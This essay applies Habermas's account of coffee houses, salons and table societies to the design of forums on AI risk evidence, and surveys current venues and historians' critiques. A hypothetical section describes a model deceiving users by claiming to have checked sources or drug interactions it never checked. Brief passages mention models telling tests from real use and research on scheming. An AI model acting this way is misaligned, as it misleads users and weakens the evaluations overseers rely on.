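# Habermas's Public Sphere as a Model for Forums on AI Risk Evidence

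## How Habermas described coffee houses, salons and table societies

The public sphere is the space between state and household in which private people debate matters of general concern and form public opinion. The German philosopher and sociologist Jürgen Habermas (18 June 1929 – 14 March 2026) set out the idea in *The Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere* (1962, English translation 1989). He traced the public sphere of Britain, France and Germany back to the London coffee house, the Paris salon and the German table society (*Tischgesellschaft*), a learned or literary club where people of different rank met for discussion. There, he argued, private people learned to judge books, plays and paintings through debate, and then went on to judge governments in the same way.

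People now argue in public about what AI systems can do and what harm they might cause, and coffee houses, salons and table societies may offer lessons for designing forums for that debate. Much of the debate concerns frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, which are usually built and held by private companies. The evidence comes largely from evaluations, which are structured tests of a model's abilities or behavior. A developer reports its tests, along with the model's risks and safeguards, in a system card, usually at release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages, and Anthropic ran the majority of the evaluations in it in-house. The leading models are mostly closed, meaning that the company does not publish their internal parameters (weights), so outsiders can at most send inputs and read outputs. In *International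 AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) add that evidence on risks emerges slowly and that testing before release has become harder, partly because models more often distinguish tests from real use. Most people with a stake in the debate therefore cannot examine the models themselves. Whether a form of debate that developed around novels and paintings can work under these conditions depends first on what Habermas thought happened in the venues.

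### The book and its limits

Habermas belonged to the generation that came of age in 1945. At fifteen he was called up to man the defences on the western front, and within about a year he was learning from the Nuremberg trials what his country had done. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, he later described himself as a product of "reeducation" who had learned to see the constitutional state of the French, American or English kind as a historical achievement. He wrote the book on the public sphere at Marburg as his habilitation, the second thesis that German academics write to qualify for a chair. Max Horkheimer, who considered him a dangerous Marxist, had in effect pushed him out of the Institute for Social Research in Frankfurt.

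Habermas's book is a work of historical sociology, and its preface contains two reservations that matter to anyone borrowing from it. Habermas offered a "stylized picture" of the liberal, middle-class public sphere and left aside the "plebeian" one that appeared under Robespierre and again among the Chartists, the British workers' movement for the vote. He also wrote that the public sphere belongs to a particular epoch, and that nobody can separate the category from its history and apply it to other situations that are similar only in form.

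Taken strictly, the latter reservation would rule out using the coffee house as a template for anything in 2026. Habermas was less strict in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes him as building an ideal type from the eighteenth century to criticise the public spheres of modern democracies, and he kept using the concept for the rest of his career, even for debate across national borders. It seems fair to read his account as a standard for judging a forum, without assuming that copying the old arrangements will bring back the old effects.

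### Publicity before there was debate

Habermas's account begins with what he called representative publicness, in which rulers displayed their status before an audience that did not debate. A medieval lord represented a higher power by making it visible in his own person, through badges, dress, bearing and formal speech. He did not act on anyone's behalf, as a deputy or lawyer does. Nobles represented their lordship, as Habermas put it, "not for but 'before' the people". Being public was an attribute of a person of rank, something like a title, that he carried everywhere.

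The audience was still necessary. Common people watched the great court festivities of the seventeenth century from the streets and, according to one contemporary report, had the most fun. The king's bed at Versailles stood on a platform like a stage, behind a barrier for spectators, because his getting up and going to bed were daily ceremonies. The Church kept the central part of its display secret from most of the congregation, who could not follow the Latin in which priests read the Mass and the Bible.

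By the seventeenth century, merchants had organised the first regular mails to get reliable news of distant markets. They did not want their letters printed, but professional newsletter writers could earn more by selling the same item many times. Governments then began using the printed sheets to announce decrees, which they addressed to their subjects as "the public". When a newspaper in Halle began to carry learned articles in 1729, the Prussian king ordered the university's professors to take turns supplying them. Habermas noted the irony that the state had helped to bring together the readers who would soon criticise it.

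In 1784 Frederick II of Prussia declared that a private person had no right to publish judgments on the acts of sovereigns, officials and courts, "because he lacks complete knowledge of circumstances and motives". Habermas quotes this as a view already out of date in Britain and France. But the argument is based on who holds the information, so it still has some force wherever one side knows much more than the other.

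### Three kinds of venue

The coachman of a merchant in the Levant trade opened London's first coffee house around the middle of the seventeenth century. Habermas dated the coffee houses' golden age to between 1680 and 1730 and wrote that London had 3,000 of them by the first decade of the eighteenth century, each with a core of regulars. He took such details from older literary and social histories, and historians have since questioned the evidence for his English case. The poet John Dryden presided over a circle of younger writers at Will's, and a little later the essayists Joseph Addison and Richard Steele gathered their "little senate" at Button's. Customers also came from the broader middle class, including craftsmen and shopkeepers, and Habermas cites a report that the wealthy shopkeeper visited several times a day. Women could not take part, and a pamphlet of 1674 purported to be their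 petition against coffee.

One of the book's endnotes quotes an 1857 article that lists the coffee houses by clientele: lawyers at Nando's or the Grecian, stock dealers at Garraway's or Jonathan's, clergymen at Child's, Whig politicians at the St James's and the Smyrna, and Tories at the Cocoa-Tree. A good deal of coffee-house talk was therefore among people of the same trade or party.

The Paris salon began as an aristocratic reception in a private house. It became important after 1715, when the regent, Philip of Orléans, moved the royal residence from Versailles to Paris and the court stopped dominating cultural life. A hostess presided over gatherings where nobles with no political function, and the rich financiers and officials who copied them, met writers and scientists as equals. The sons of princes sat with the sons of watchmakers. Habermas writes that the salon "held the monopoly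 of first publication". Almost every great French writer of the century tried out his main ideas in conversation there before printing them, and even new music had to win approval there first. Conversation mixed theatre, politics, travel and health, and often treated serious subjects more lightly than trivial ones.

Salon discussion also committed nobody to anything, which is the main contrast Habermas drew between the two cities. The English nobles and merchants in the coffee house still represented landed and moneyed interests, so an argument that started with a play could move on to trade or taxes and have consequences. People in the salon had no such power, and the form of the gathering more or less guaranteed that their discussions would have no effect, at least not immediately.

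Germany had no capital city to rival its many courts, and its table societies were fewer and quieter than the venues of London and Paris. Their members were mostly middle-class academics, along with officials of the small princely capitals. The societies grew out of the literary societies of the seventeenth century. The critic Johann Christoph Gottsched founded the first of the later "German Societies" in Leipzig in 1727. Members focused on the German language, which they saw as the medium in which people could meet simply as human beings. One of the older societies wrote in its founding document that it aimed to bring about "an equality and association among persons of unequal social status". Such equality could exist only at a distance from the state, and many of these groups, like the Masonic lodges, met behind closed doors.

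Towards the end of the century, reading societies took over much of this role, and Germany had more than 270 of them. They kept rooms where members could read newspapers and journals and then discuss them. They had written bylaws, an elected committee and majority votes on whom to admit. They forbade gambling and excluded women. Of all the groups in the book, they came nearest to having a constitution, which makes them a closer precedent for a designed forum than the more famous coffee houses.

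### What the venues had in common

Habermas knew how unlike these gatherings were in size, membership, tone and subject. What they shared, he thought, was continuing discussion among private people, and from this he drew three criteria, which fill barely two pages of the English edition:

1. Participants disregard rank.
2. Debate extends to matters that nobody had previously been free to question.
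3. The public is in principle open to all.

Habermas described people in these gatherings as disregarding rank, which is different from being equal. They knew who held a title but agreed to behave as though it made no difference, with what he called "a tact befitting equals", so that the better argument could prevail over the higher title. In principle they also set aside money and office, so a man's creditor or customer had no more claim to his agreement than anyone else.

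Discussion of new subjects depended on the market. As long as painters, composers and philosophers worked for court and Church, those patrons also had the authority to decide what the works meant. Once publishers and concert promoters sold such works to anyone who could pay, the patrons lost that authority, and buyers had to work out the meaning by discussing it among themselves.

Discussion was also open in principle because books and tickets were sold on the open market. Anyone who could buy them had access to what was being discussed, so no circle could close itself off and claim to be the whole public. Members of a coffee-house circle or a reading society saw themselves as a small part of a much larger body of readers, listeners and spectators, and could at most claim to speak for it. In the same passage, Habermas limited this public to people "insofar as they were propertied and educated".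 At the start of the eighteenth century, more than half the population lived on the margins of subsistence, and most of them could neither read nor afford a novel.

Habermas wrote that the coffee houses, salons and societies had not realised this idea "in earnest", but that it had become part of the institution and so stood as an objective claim. He considered it "at least consequential", even though it was not realised.

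The rules on the wall of Paul Greenwood's coffee house in 1674, which the historian Ioannes Chountis de Fabbri quotes in Engelsberg Ideas' *Jürgen Habermas' lost world*, suggest what that sentence could mean in practice. They welcome gentry and tradesmen alike and include the line "Pre-eminence of Place, none here should Mind". Some gentlemen no doubt objected, but a shopkeeper whom one of them tried to turn out of his seat could now point to the rule. Evidence that the coffee houses were snobbish does not refute a claim of this kind. A critic would have to show that the professed rule changed nothing, or that it served mainly to hide who had been left out. A defender of the claim must also point to actual consequences, and most of those that Habermas offers are political.

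### Periodicals, the lion's head and the critic

Only a few dozen people can hold a discussion in a room, so a city with thousands of such rooms has thousands of separate discussions. By 1709, when Steele's *Tatler* first appeared, there were so many of these circles that only a journal could keep them in contact. The *Tatler* soon had a print run of 4,000 copies. Addison and Steele later estimated that each copy of its successor, the *Spectator*, reached some twenty readers, many of them in coffee houses.

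Coffee house customers discussed each issue of the paper at their tables and wrote to the editor about it. He published a selection of their letters every week, which customers then discussed as well. Readers posted their letters through the jaws of a lion's head on the west side of Button's Coffee House, and the paper printed the selection as the "Roaring of the Lion". Many articles took the form of dialogues, and some later weeklies left off the date to suggest one unbroken conversation. Habermas describes the arrangement as a single discussion that passed into another medium and returned, through reading, to the place where it had begun. It worked because people with no standing in the literary world knew where to send an objection and had some chance of seeing it in print, although an editor still chose which letters appeared.

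Painting was harder to open to public judgment, because judging it had belonged to a small circle of privileged, expert collectors. The French Academy of Art held its first public exhibition in the later seventeenth century, but such exhibitions became regular only after 1737. In 1747 the critic La Font published the principle that Habermas treats as a turning point. La Font wrote that a painting on exhibition is like a printed book or a play on the stage, and that "anyone has the right to judge it."

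After the connoisseurs lost their control, the public still wanted guidance, and it came from a new kind of critic whom Germans called the *Kunstrichter*, or judge of art. Denis Diderot, who reviewed the Academy's exhibitions from 1759, was the first great example. The critic spoke for the public against the artists, as one layman among others, but he also tried to educate that public when he thought it was following fashion or dogma. These roles were in tension, but he could fill both because of how the public treated expertise. Habermas explains in an endnote that the public recognised experts only so far as they convinced others by argument and nobody corrected them with a better one. In theory, any reader could make that correction.

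The rule is attractive, but it depends on an easily overlooked condition, which is that the public can examine the work being judged. A visitor who distrusted Diderot's account of a painting could look at it on the wall, and La Font's statement of the right to judge begins with the words "on exhibition". The same holds for the novel and the play. In every case Habermas gives from the arts, the critic and the public had the same object before them and differed only in how well they could interpret it.

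### From novels to state budgets

Habermas called the literary public sphere a training ground. Readers of Samuel Richardson's *Pamela* (1740), the century's model of the domestic novel, discussed feelings and family life, and grew used to addressing one another as human beings, under rules that applied regardless of rank. They kept this habit when they turned to taxes and trade. They demanded general laws in place of decrees, and assumed that what served property owners served humanity. Habermas called that assumption a fiction, but a useful one against absolute monarchs. The literary and political publics also had different members. Women, apprentices and servants were often keener readers than the heads of households, but law and custom shut women and dependants out of politics.

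The change came first in London. In the 1670s the government was already issuing proclamations against the coffee houses, where men presumed to criticise the state by "speaking evil of things they understand not". Habermas dates its real beginning to 1694 and 1695, with the founding of the Bank of England, the first cabinet government and the end of censorship before publication. Parliament ended this censorship by letting the Licensing Act of 1662 lapse, as Engelsberg Ideas explains.

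Habermas traces politicians' interest in what coffee drinkers thought to party conflict, since freedom to print does not explain it. A party that could not win in Parliament had good reason to take the dispute to the public, and once it did, the majority had to give reasons too. Robert Harley was the first statesman to see the political use of the press, and he hired writers such as Daniel Defoe to argue his case in the journals. In 1726 the Tory leader Lord Bolingbroke launched the *Craftsman*, and with it a press that routinely criticized the government.

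For most of the century, these critics had no right to read the proceedings of the Parliament they debated. Parliament treated reports of its debates as a breach of privilege and tightened the ban in 1738. The London alderman John Wilkes effectively ended the ban in 1771. One journalist, "Memory" Woodfall, sat in the gallery without taking notes and afterwards wrote out sixteen columns of speeches word for word. Reporters got an official place in the gallery only in 1803. The debate had started long before its participants gained access to the evidence, which they did by repeatedly breaking the rules.

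In 1792 the opposition leader Charles James Fox told the House of Commons that he ought "to give the public the means of forming an opinion". The year before, public opinion had pushed the prime minister, William Pitt, into dropping his preparations for war with Russia. Habermas cautions against making too much of such episodes. The mass petitions that campaigners had organised since 1680 mostly failed, and when Parliament was dissolved after petitions, as in 1701 and 1710, the Crown was using the petitions for its own ends.

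The record is thinner on the continent. French censors had to approve every printed line until the Revolution, so political journalism could hardly develop. The finance minister Jacques Necker made the first breach in this control when he published the balance of the state budget, and the king dismissed him three months later. In Germany, a political journal might print 4,000 copies under a tolerant ruler's protection, but two editors in the south-west who tried the same thing were imprisoned. One died in prison and the other spent ten years in a fortress. If the venues mattered, it was mainly where a divided ruling class needed an audience.

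According to Habermas, salons, clubs and family reading circles lost influence from the middle of the nineteenth century, and advertising and the mass media turned a public that had debated culture into one that consumed it. Publicity became display again, now controlled by companies, political parties and public-relations firms. He coined the word "refeudalisation" for this reversal.

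## The case for building AI risk forums on Habermas's three criteria

AI companies publish much of the evidence about their own models, and they could easily use it for the staged publicity that Habermas called refeudalisation. One response is to write his three criteria into the rules of forums on AI risk: participants disregard rank, may question anything and in principle admit everyone. A forum's designer can adopt these criteria without believing that any coffee house met them, just as courts keep the rule of impartiality even though judges have often favoured their friends.

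A written rule, like those on Greenwood's wall, is useful even when people break it, because it shows how far practice falls short. In *Managing Algorithmic Accountability*, Buhmann, Paßmann and Fieseler (2020) defend their own ideal for debates about algorithms in the same way. They concede that real debates never match it, but argue that the mismatches show which constraints need attention.

AI somewhat strengthens the case for these forums. Developers know how they trained a model, but many of its effects appear only in use, so users hold evidence that the company lacks. Companies may also be tempted to use complexity as an excuse for not explaining their systems. Buhmann and colleagues repeat the business ethicist Kirsten Martin's point that if "too complicated to explain" were an acceptable answer, companies would have a reason to build complicated systems.

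### From Habermas to algorithms

Alexander Buhmann and Christian Fieseler, who study communication at BI Norwegian Business School, worked out how Habermas's ideas might apply to AI in a series of papers, the first with Johannes Paßmann of Siegen University. They began with three choices open to a company whose algorithm has drawn criticism. It can use lobbying and public relations to try to shape what people expect of it. It can conform to existing standards, which works only where clear standards exist. Or it can argue openly with its critics about what they should be able to expect. Buhmann and colleagues favour open argument for opaque software that keeps changing, because no single report can account for such a system.

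They judge the quality of the argument by four principles that Patrizia Nanz and Jens Steffek developed for international governance. The principles rest on discourse ethics, Habermas's later theory of how people should settle competing claims by giving reasons. *Participation* means that everyone a system might harm has equal access to the forum. *Comprehension* means that participants have full information about the problem and the proposed solutions. *Multivocality* means that all relevant arguments get a hearing. *Responsiveness* means that what people say can change the decision.

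Participation and multivocality largely overlap with Habermas's openness and freedom to question. Comprehension and responsiveness are additional criteria, which coffee-house critics could do without because they had the book in front of them and nobody had to act on their verdict.

Buhmann and colleagues applied the principles to criminal justice algorithms, which most American states use to predict whether a defendant will offend again. Journalists and lawyers joined the debate, but often only after officials had adopted the software. Comprehension was poor because the vendors published some validation studies of their own but not how the software calculated its scores. Most of the arguments came from vendors, defence advocates and a few campaign groups, and the advocates complained that they could not challenge a score's validity at sentencing hearings. Buhmann and colleagues found little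 evidence about responsiveness, beyond some cases in which a challenge to a score had succeeded. Their assessment is a sketch from published material, not a measurement, but it identifies a specific problem, which is that people could join the debate without being able to see how the software worked.

### How the framework deals with opacity

Buhmann and Fieseler (2023), in *Deep Learning Meets Deep Democracy*, distinguish three reasons why people fail to understand an AI system. Strategic opacity is deliberate secrecy, whether to protect users' privacy, stay ahead of competitors or escape accountability. Expert opacity means that only specialists can understand the system, and a company can make this worse by publishing more information than anyone can absorb. True opacity means that even the developers cannot understand the system, because a learning system's behaviour emerges in practice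 and programmers build on code they did not write.

The 2020 paper lists several partial remedies for secrecy. Outsiders can infer how a system works from its inputs and outputs, as journalists did with the iPhone's autocorrection. They can also send in simulated users or rely on a trusted third party with privileged access. Expert opacity calls for translators. Buhmann and Fieseler's *Avoiding our worst nightmares of artificial intelligence* (BI Norwegian Business School, 2021) summarises the 2021 version of their framework, which gives that job to journalists and activists and asks developers to disclose the shortcomings of their own technology. Buhmann and Fieseler offer only continued discussion for true opacity, with users reporting what goes wrong and experts revising their assessments. The 2020 paper adds a modest duty to state openly which parts of a system nobody understands, which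 seems well suited to AI risk.

The 2023 paper turns this into three duties for companies: to avoid harm, to do good and to support the institutions that make it possible to check on both. Buhmann and Fieseler apply each duty to the evidence a system relies on, the outcomes it produces and how traceable its workings are, which makes nine specific duties. They put most weight on governing traceability, because a harm has to be detected before anyone can manage it.

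They also accept that no single venue can be fully expert and fully open, so they divide the work:

- Expert committees and councils handle narrow technical questions, such as how reliable a system is and what data it uses. Industry specialists take an active part here. They explain to one another how the system works, and they owe outsiders reasons for what it does.
- The wider public judges effects and values, mostly once a system is in use. It raises problems the experts missed and can refuse to accept their proposals.
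- "Mini-publics", such as citizen panels and interest groups, translate between the experts and the public. Buhmann and Fieseler would keep the industry out of these wherever possible.

Citizens in this scheme need grounds for trusting how the experts reached their view, but they do not have to examine the system or even follow the experts' reasoning. Buhmann and Fieseler take one way of providing those grounds from the political theorist Alfred Moore. An expert panel votes, and the losing side then confirms that it had ample opportunity to prevent the decision and that the majority took its objections seriously. A forum on AI risk could adopt this with almost no extra work. But the confirmation shows only that the discussion was fair, and the panel could still be wrong if every member relied on the same faulty data from the developer.

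Companies may also decline to take part. Buhmann and Fieseler admit that firms have self-interested reasons to guard their information, and that critics dismiss much of the industry's ethical activity as "ethics washing". They reply that ceremonial gestures are often an early stage of real commitment, and that a company unable to explain its systems has to win acceptance some other way. This is a prediction about how firms will behave, and the scheme does not rely on penalties for firms that behave otherwise. Buhmann and Fieseler leave to later research whether mini-publics would improve public debate or displace it.

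### The criteria as working rules

A forum on AI risk can apply Habermas's criterion of disregard of rank in how it handles submissions. Editors remove the name and employer, and ask companies, professors and amateurs alike for the prompts, model version, date, number of runs and scoring method. After deciding whether to publish, they restore the names, because readers need to know who stands to gain from a result. Anonymity will sometimes fail, as when a paper reports tests on an unreleased model and everyone can guess who wrote it. Requiring the same evidence from everyone would still help. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer, a publication about AI, that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its downsides (*The perils of AI safety’s insularity*).

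In such a forum, freedom to question would mean a right to put items on the agenda. Suppose any question backed by fifty registered readers goes to the developer, who has thirty days to answer it or publish a reason for not answering. A deadline and a public list of unanswered questions would leave less to an editor's discretion than the lion's head letterbox at Button's coffee house did. They would also attract organised campaigns, so moderators would need the power to merge duplicate questions and remove fake accounts, but not to drop a question because it is unwelcome.

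Openness means that the forum publishes the whole exchange for free, including the reviews, the developer's reply and comments from any reader. Moderators publicly explain why they reject anything. To meet the principle of responsiveness, editors would also record whether the author then corrected a number, the developer changed the model or nobody did anything.

All this takes labour, and even an established venue can run short of it. The social-science preprint server SocArXiv paused new submissions on AI topics for about three months from November 2025, partly to relieve its moderators, according to its director (Cohen, 2026). It still accepted some empirical research on AI in society, case by case.

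### Where people debate AI risk now

Some forums already follow parts of these rules. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the web forum LessWrong in 2009 to improve human reasoning, and AI has become one of its main subjects. Moderators check each newcomer's first post or comment. The site's guide for new users sets an especially high standard for newcomers who write about AI and encourages them to read Yudkowsky's essays first. LessWrong also forbids first-time writers from submitting any AI-generated text. Moderators explain rejections publicly, and in *A letter to the editor*, a newcomer describes reading through those comments to learn what the site would not accept.

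Readers on LessWrong can vote on a comment's quality separately from whether they agree with it, so they can reward a good argument for a conclusion they reject. This is a good design for a forum where the better argument should win. However, votes from users who have earned more approval from others can count for more, which brings back a kind of rank.

The Alignment Forum, which the LessWrong team launched in 2018, is a smaller venue for research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values. According to the forum's 2021 guide, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, about 50 to 100 members can post without review. Working on alignment professionally is not enough to qualify. Outsiders can submit posts, and according to the forum's *Note! This is how submissions work for non-members*, moderators decide within three days and explain any refusal in at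 least one sentence. Meanwhile, the post appears on LessWrong, where anyone can discuss it. LessWrong also displays everything from the Alignment Forum and lets its own users comment there.

Membership has caused friction on the Alignment Forum. *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* is a complaint by a researcher who could not answer comments on a post he co-wrote in 2021 because the moderators had refused him membership. Under the LessWrong copy of the complaint, the moderators' side explained that they do not respond to applications but consider them when they next send out invitations. Under the forum's guide, however, non-members can join the discussion of their own posts once a moderator or member has promoted those posts.

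Researchers outside this circle, and many inside it, publish on preprint servers and at machine-learning conferences. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety group Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he likened to three years in any other field. Peer review also has problems, such as overworked reviewers who hand the job to ChatGPT. Adam Gleave of the research organisation FAR.AI says people have usually seen a big paper on Twitter by the time it reaches a conference.

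A good deal of the argument over AI policy takes place in newsletters. In May 2024, during a fight over California's AI safety bill SB 1047, the policy analyst Dean Ball praised the debate in *The AI Republic of Letters*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional. (The republic of letters was the early modern name for scholars who corresponded across borders.) Ball had criticised the bill forcefully and thought its supporters wrong, sometimes "anti-empirical", but he found most of them honest and called the debate among the most elevated he had seen in public policy. He doubted that it would last, because he expected larger economic stakes to lower the tone and government to coarsen it further. His essay is good evidence that opponents can argue in good faith without formal rules, at least while little money is at stake. It is weaker evidence about access, because the people he praises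 already had newsletters and podcasts.

Official venues are more selective. The International AI Safety Report draws on more than 100 experts, and governments and international organisations nominate its advisory panel. Governments have held AI summits since the 2023 meeting at Bletchley Park, and in August 2025 the UN General Assembly decided to create a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Incident databases only collect reports of harm that AI has caused or nearly caused.

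| Venue | Who may speak | Who sets the questions | Who may read | Are replies published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong | Anyone, after moderators approve a first post | Writers, while votes affect what readers notice | Anyone | Yes, below the post |
| Alignment Forum | Members; others after review | Mostly members | Anyone | Yes, and outsiders can reply on LessWrong |
| Preprint servers | Authors whose papers pass moderation | Authors | Anyone | Seldom beside the paper |
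| Machine-learning conferences | Authors whose papers pass peer review | Authors, reviewers and organisers | Usually anyone | Some conferences publish reviews |
| Newsletters and social media | Anyone, though few have many readers | Writers with large followings | Usually anyone; some newsletters charge | Usually |
| Incident databases | Often anyone, but editors select | Editors | Usually anyone | Sometimes |
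| International AI Safety Report | Chosen experts and official nominees | The chair, writers and advisers | Anyone | Not alongside the report |
| AI summits | Governments and their guests | Mainly the host government | Anyone for final statements; guests for closed sessions | Statements, but seldom the discussion |
| UN panel and dialogue | Appointed experts; governments and other participants | UN member states, within the mandate | Anyone for published reports | Formal statements |

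Anyone with an internet connection can read most of what these venues publish. The bigger problem is that, although outsiders can raise almost any question on LessWrong or in a newsletter, none of the nine venues gives them a way to make a developer answer.

### The charge of insularity

Critics say that even the open forums belong to a small circle. In late 2025, the publication Transformer described how AI safety researchers, tired of slow journals and short of university funding, built their own system of training, grants and publication. Many of the donors have ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good per dollar. One of them, Coefficient Giving, which is also Transformer's main funder, had spent more than $205 million since January 2024 on groups working on the arrival of transformative AI. A founder and several researchers at METR, a non-profit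 that evaluates frontier models, came from the companies that build them.

In such a setting, personal acquaintance easily takes the place of rank. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for a new team, said it was much easier to take someone he already knew, because he would have to vet a stranger. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they avoided mainstream venues, and a common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Relying on such a small circle may also reduce accuracy. Researchers who reviewed claims about "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues its own aims, warned that a small set of overlapping authors might read too much into the evidence, as researchers on ape language did 50 years ago.

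AI safety experts also make this complaint about their own community. *The AI safety movement needs normies* (Transformer, 2026) cites a survey in which 17 prominent experts named excessive insularity and overly theoretical argument as the community's biggest mistakes. The sample is small, but the experts had little to gain from criticizing their own community. The article also lists people whom AI already affects but who rarely appear in these discussions, such as women humiliated by deepfakes and content moderators in Nairobi.

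This evidence explains how a stranger's sound result might go unread, a problem that anonymous submission addresses. But most of the evidence comes from interviews, and none of it proves that any particular finding is wrong. Close ties also help people share results quickly.

The commentator Anton Leicht fears that a popular AI safety movement would drop the danger of human extinction in favour of causes that attract more support, such as a halt to data centres, and would squander the experts' credibility. He is talking about political campaigns, but the worry also applies to a forum whose readers set the agenda. In a 2025 poll by Seismic, existential risk came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group, so such a forum might well spend most of its time on jobs, surveillance and children. A sensible compromise is to fix the subject in advance, for instance the behaviour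 of released models, and let anyone raise questions within it.

### An invented example

Consider a hypothetical example in which an unaffiliated researcher tests a released model in 1,000 conversations and judges that it deceives the user in 30 of them (3%), typically by claiming to have checked a source it never opened. Even if her conversations were a random sample of the kind she wants to study, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 4% because of chance alone.

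She sends the forum her prompts, transcripts and scoring rules. The editors hide her name, and the reviewers ask for a second person to score the conversations independently, as they would if a company had submitted the report. The two scorers mostly agree, and the forum publishes the report. Fifty readers then back a question to the developer about how often the model claims to have made checks it did not make.

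Readers go through the transcripts while they wait. A programmer shows that in 12 of the 30 conversations the model had received a garbled page and could have mistaken it for the source, so the researcher reclassifies those as errors. A pharmacist finds five more cases that both scorers had passed as honest, in which the model claimed to have checked for drug interactions but hadn't. These corrections bring the count to 23, or 2.3%. Both improve the report, and neither reader needed a title to be heard.

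The developer replies on the thirtieth day that its own test of 50,000 conversations found a rate of 0.2%. It considers her prompts atypical and will not release its transcripts because they contain private user data.

At this step the rules have produced an answer, but they cannot settle whether the report or the answer is correct. Each figure might be correct for a different set of prompts. The developer might have defined deception more narrowly, or tested a later version of the model. Even the programmer's distinction between error and deception may depend on what happened inside the model, which outsiders cannot inspect if the model is closed. Other people can rerun the researcher's prompts as long as the version the researcher tested remains available, but they cannot repeat the company's test.

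Further debate will not resolve the difference between 2.3% and 0.2%, and a vote would only record which side argued more persuasively. Disregarding rank does not help either, because readers who set aside both parties' reputations can still inspect the data behind only one of the numbers. The forum can publish both figures and list the records that might explain the difference, but somebody has to examine those records.

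## The historians' case that the old venues were neither equal nor open

If coffee houses and salons produced useful debate for reasons other than Habermas's three criteria, a forum built on those criteria would copy the wrong features. Historians have challenged almost every claim in his book, especially since its English translation appeared in 1989, and much of the argument is about which documents to trust. Pamphlets, house rules and memoirs mostly record how people thought a coffee house or salon ought to work. Licences, tax lists and police reports come closer to recording who was there and on what terms.

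### Who could use a coffee house

Habermas's figure of 3,000 London coffee houses is almost certainly too high. Edward Hatton gave a similar number in his 1708 guide to the city. He recalled that neighbours had once reported an early coffee seller as a nuisance, and marvelled that London now had "near 3,000" such nuisances. Nobody has found a list of coffee houses that supports this number.

*Coffeehouses and the Rise of Science*, an unfinished working paper (Bounadi and Oehlen 2026), collects the official counts. A magistrates' survey of 1663 lists 82 coffee houses in the City of London. Poll-tax returns from the 1690s list 90 in half of the City's 26 wards, and records from 1701 add 34 in seven more wards. There were others in the districts outside the City. The first reliable total dates from 1739, when the topographer William Maitland counted 551 in London. Some houses may have closed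 by then, but a fall from 3,000 to 551 is hard to believe.

Steven Pincus argued in "Coffee Politicians Does Create" (1995), using letters, diaries, newsletters and pamphlets, that people of many ranks talked politics in coffee houses across England, Scotland and Ireland, and that this broke with the elitist, religious politics of the early seventeenth century. Some witnesses agreed, including John Houghton, an apothecary and Fellow of the Royal Society, who wrote in 1701 that in coffee houses "the rich and the poor meet together".

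Cowan (2004), in *The Rise of the Coffeehouse Reconsidered*, worked instead from the records of courts, wards and parishes, and found that authority and rank still mattered inside coffee houses. An act of 1663 required every coffee seller to hold a licence. Magistrates could refuse one to anybody they thought disloyal, and their usual test was attendance at the parish church, which in theory kept Catholics and Protestant dissenters out of the trade. A few dissenters got licences anyway. One of them, Peter Kidd of the Amsterdam coffee house, was repeatedly in court over it. In Cambridge, the vice-chancellor's licences forbade keepers to serve students below the degree of Master of Arts unless their tutors were with them. Pincus had also found women in coffee houses, but in Cowan's account they were mostly keepers and servants.

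No English jurisdiction seems to have kept a complete set of licences, and court books list the keepers who broke the rules but not what their customers said. Cowan's evidence is therefore stronger on who could open a coffee house than on who could win an argument in one. Pincus's witnesses heard the talk, but many of them loved or hated the coffee houses and had reason to exaggerate how mixed the company was. Cowan partly reconciles the two accounts by pointing out that people debated politics in coffee houses almost from the start, but for decades few of them claimed a right to do so.

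Some statistical evidence also suggests that cheap entry helped outsiders. Bounadi and Oehlen divided London into 162 areas and compared the number of "mathematical practitioners", such as teachers and instrument makers, in areas that gained a first coffee house and areas that did not. An area had 0.62 of them on average in the decade before its first coffee house opened, and the opening added about 0.68 in later decades. People with weak ties to elite circles benefited most. The result depends on the assumption that the two groups would otherwise have changed in step, but coffee houses tended to open where there were already more taverns and booksellers. The catalogue they used also includes only 31 of the 82 coffee houses in the 1663 survey.

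### The ban of 1675 and the keepers' licences

Charles II had wanted to close the coffee houses since at least 1666, when his chancellor, the Earl of Clarendon, complained that people thought they had "a charter of privilege to speak what they would". The councillor William Coventry talked the king out of it by pointing out that coffee brought in excise duty and that the king's friends also spoke more freely there than anywhere else.

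In late 1675 a pamphlet accusing the court of plotting Catholicism and absolute rule circulated in the London coffee houses. On 29 December the king banned the retail sale of coffee, chocolate, sherbet and tea from 10 January and ordered magistrates to revoke the licences. The coffee-house keepers took a petition to Whitehall on 6 January, arguing that the ban would ruin them because they had bought stock, signed leases and hired servants and apprentices.

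The next day the council considered whether the king could cancel licences that magistrates had granted under an act of Parliament. In Middlesex the licences had expired, so magistrates could refuse to renew them. In the City many were still valid, and the judges could not agree on that question. On 8 January, two days before the ban was due to begin, Charles let the houses stay open until midsummer. In return, keepers had to sign a bond promising to refuse scandalous papers, allow no false reports about the government and inform on anyone who broke these rules.

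Pincus treats this as a retreat. Cowan, drawing on the Privy Council's registers, private letters and manuscript newsletters, finds that the king kept trying to control the coffee houses. Officials arrested several people for seditious talk within days. In October 1676 the crown called off a naval expedition against the pirates of Algiers because the news had reached the coffee houses, and the secretary of state soon learned that two of his own clerks had been supplying the newsletter writers. Charles nevertheless renewed the reprieve twice, reserving the right to change his mind. When the council discussed a ban again in December 1679, the keepers brought more petitions and the council dropped the idea.

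In these petitions the keepers defended a lawful trade, never free political debate, as 140 of them had done in 1672 when royal agents harassed them. They also had friends in local government. The parish vestry of St Stephen Walbrook met in coffee houses from 1672, and Cornhill ward held its inquests in one from 1674. Because magistrates licensed the houses and ward officers did business there, a story of free citizens against the state is incomplete.

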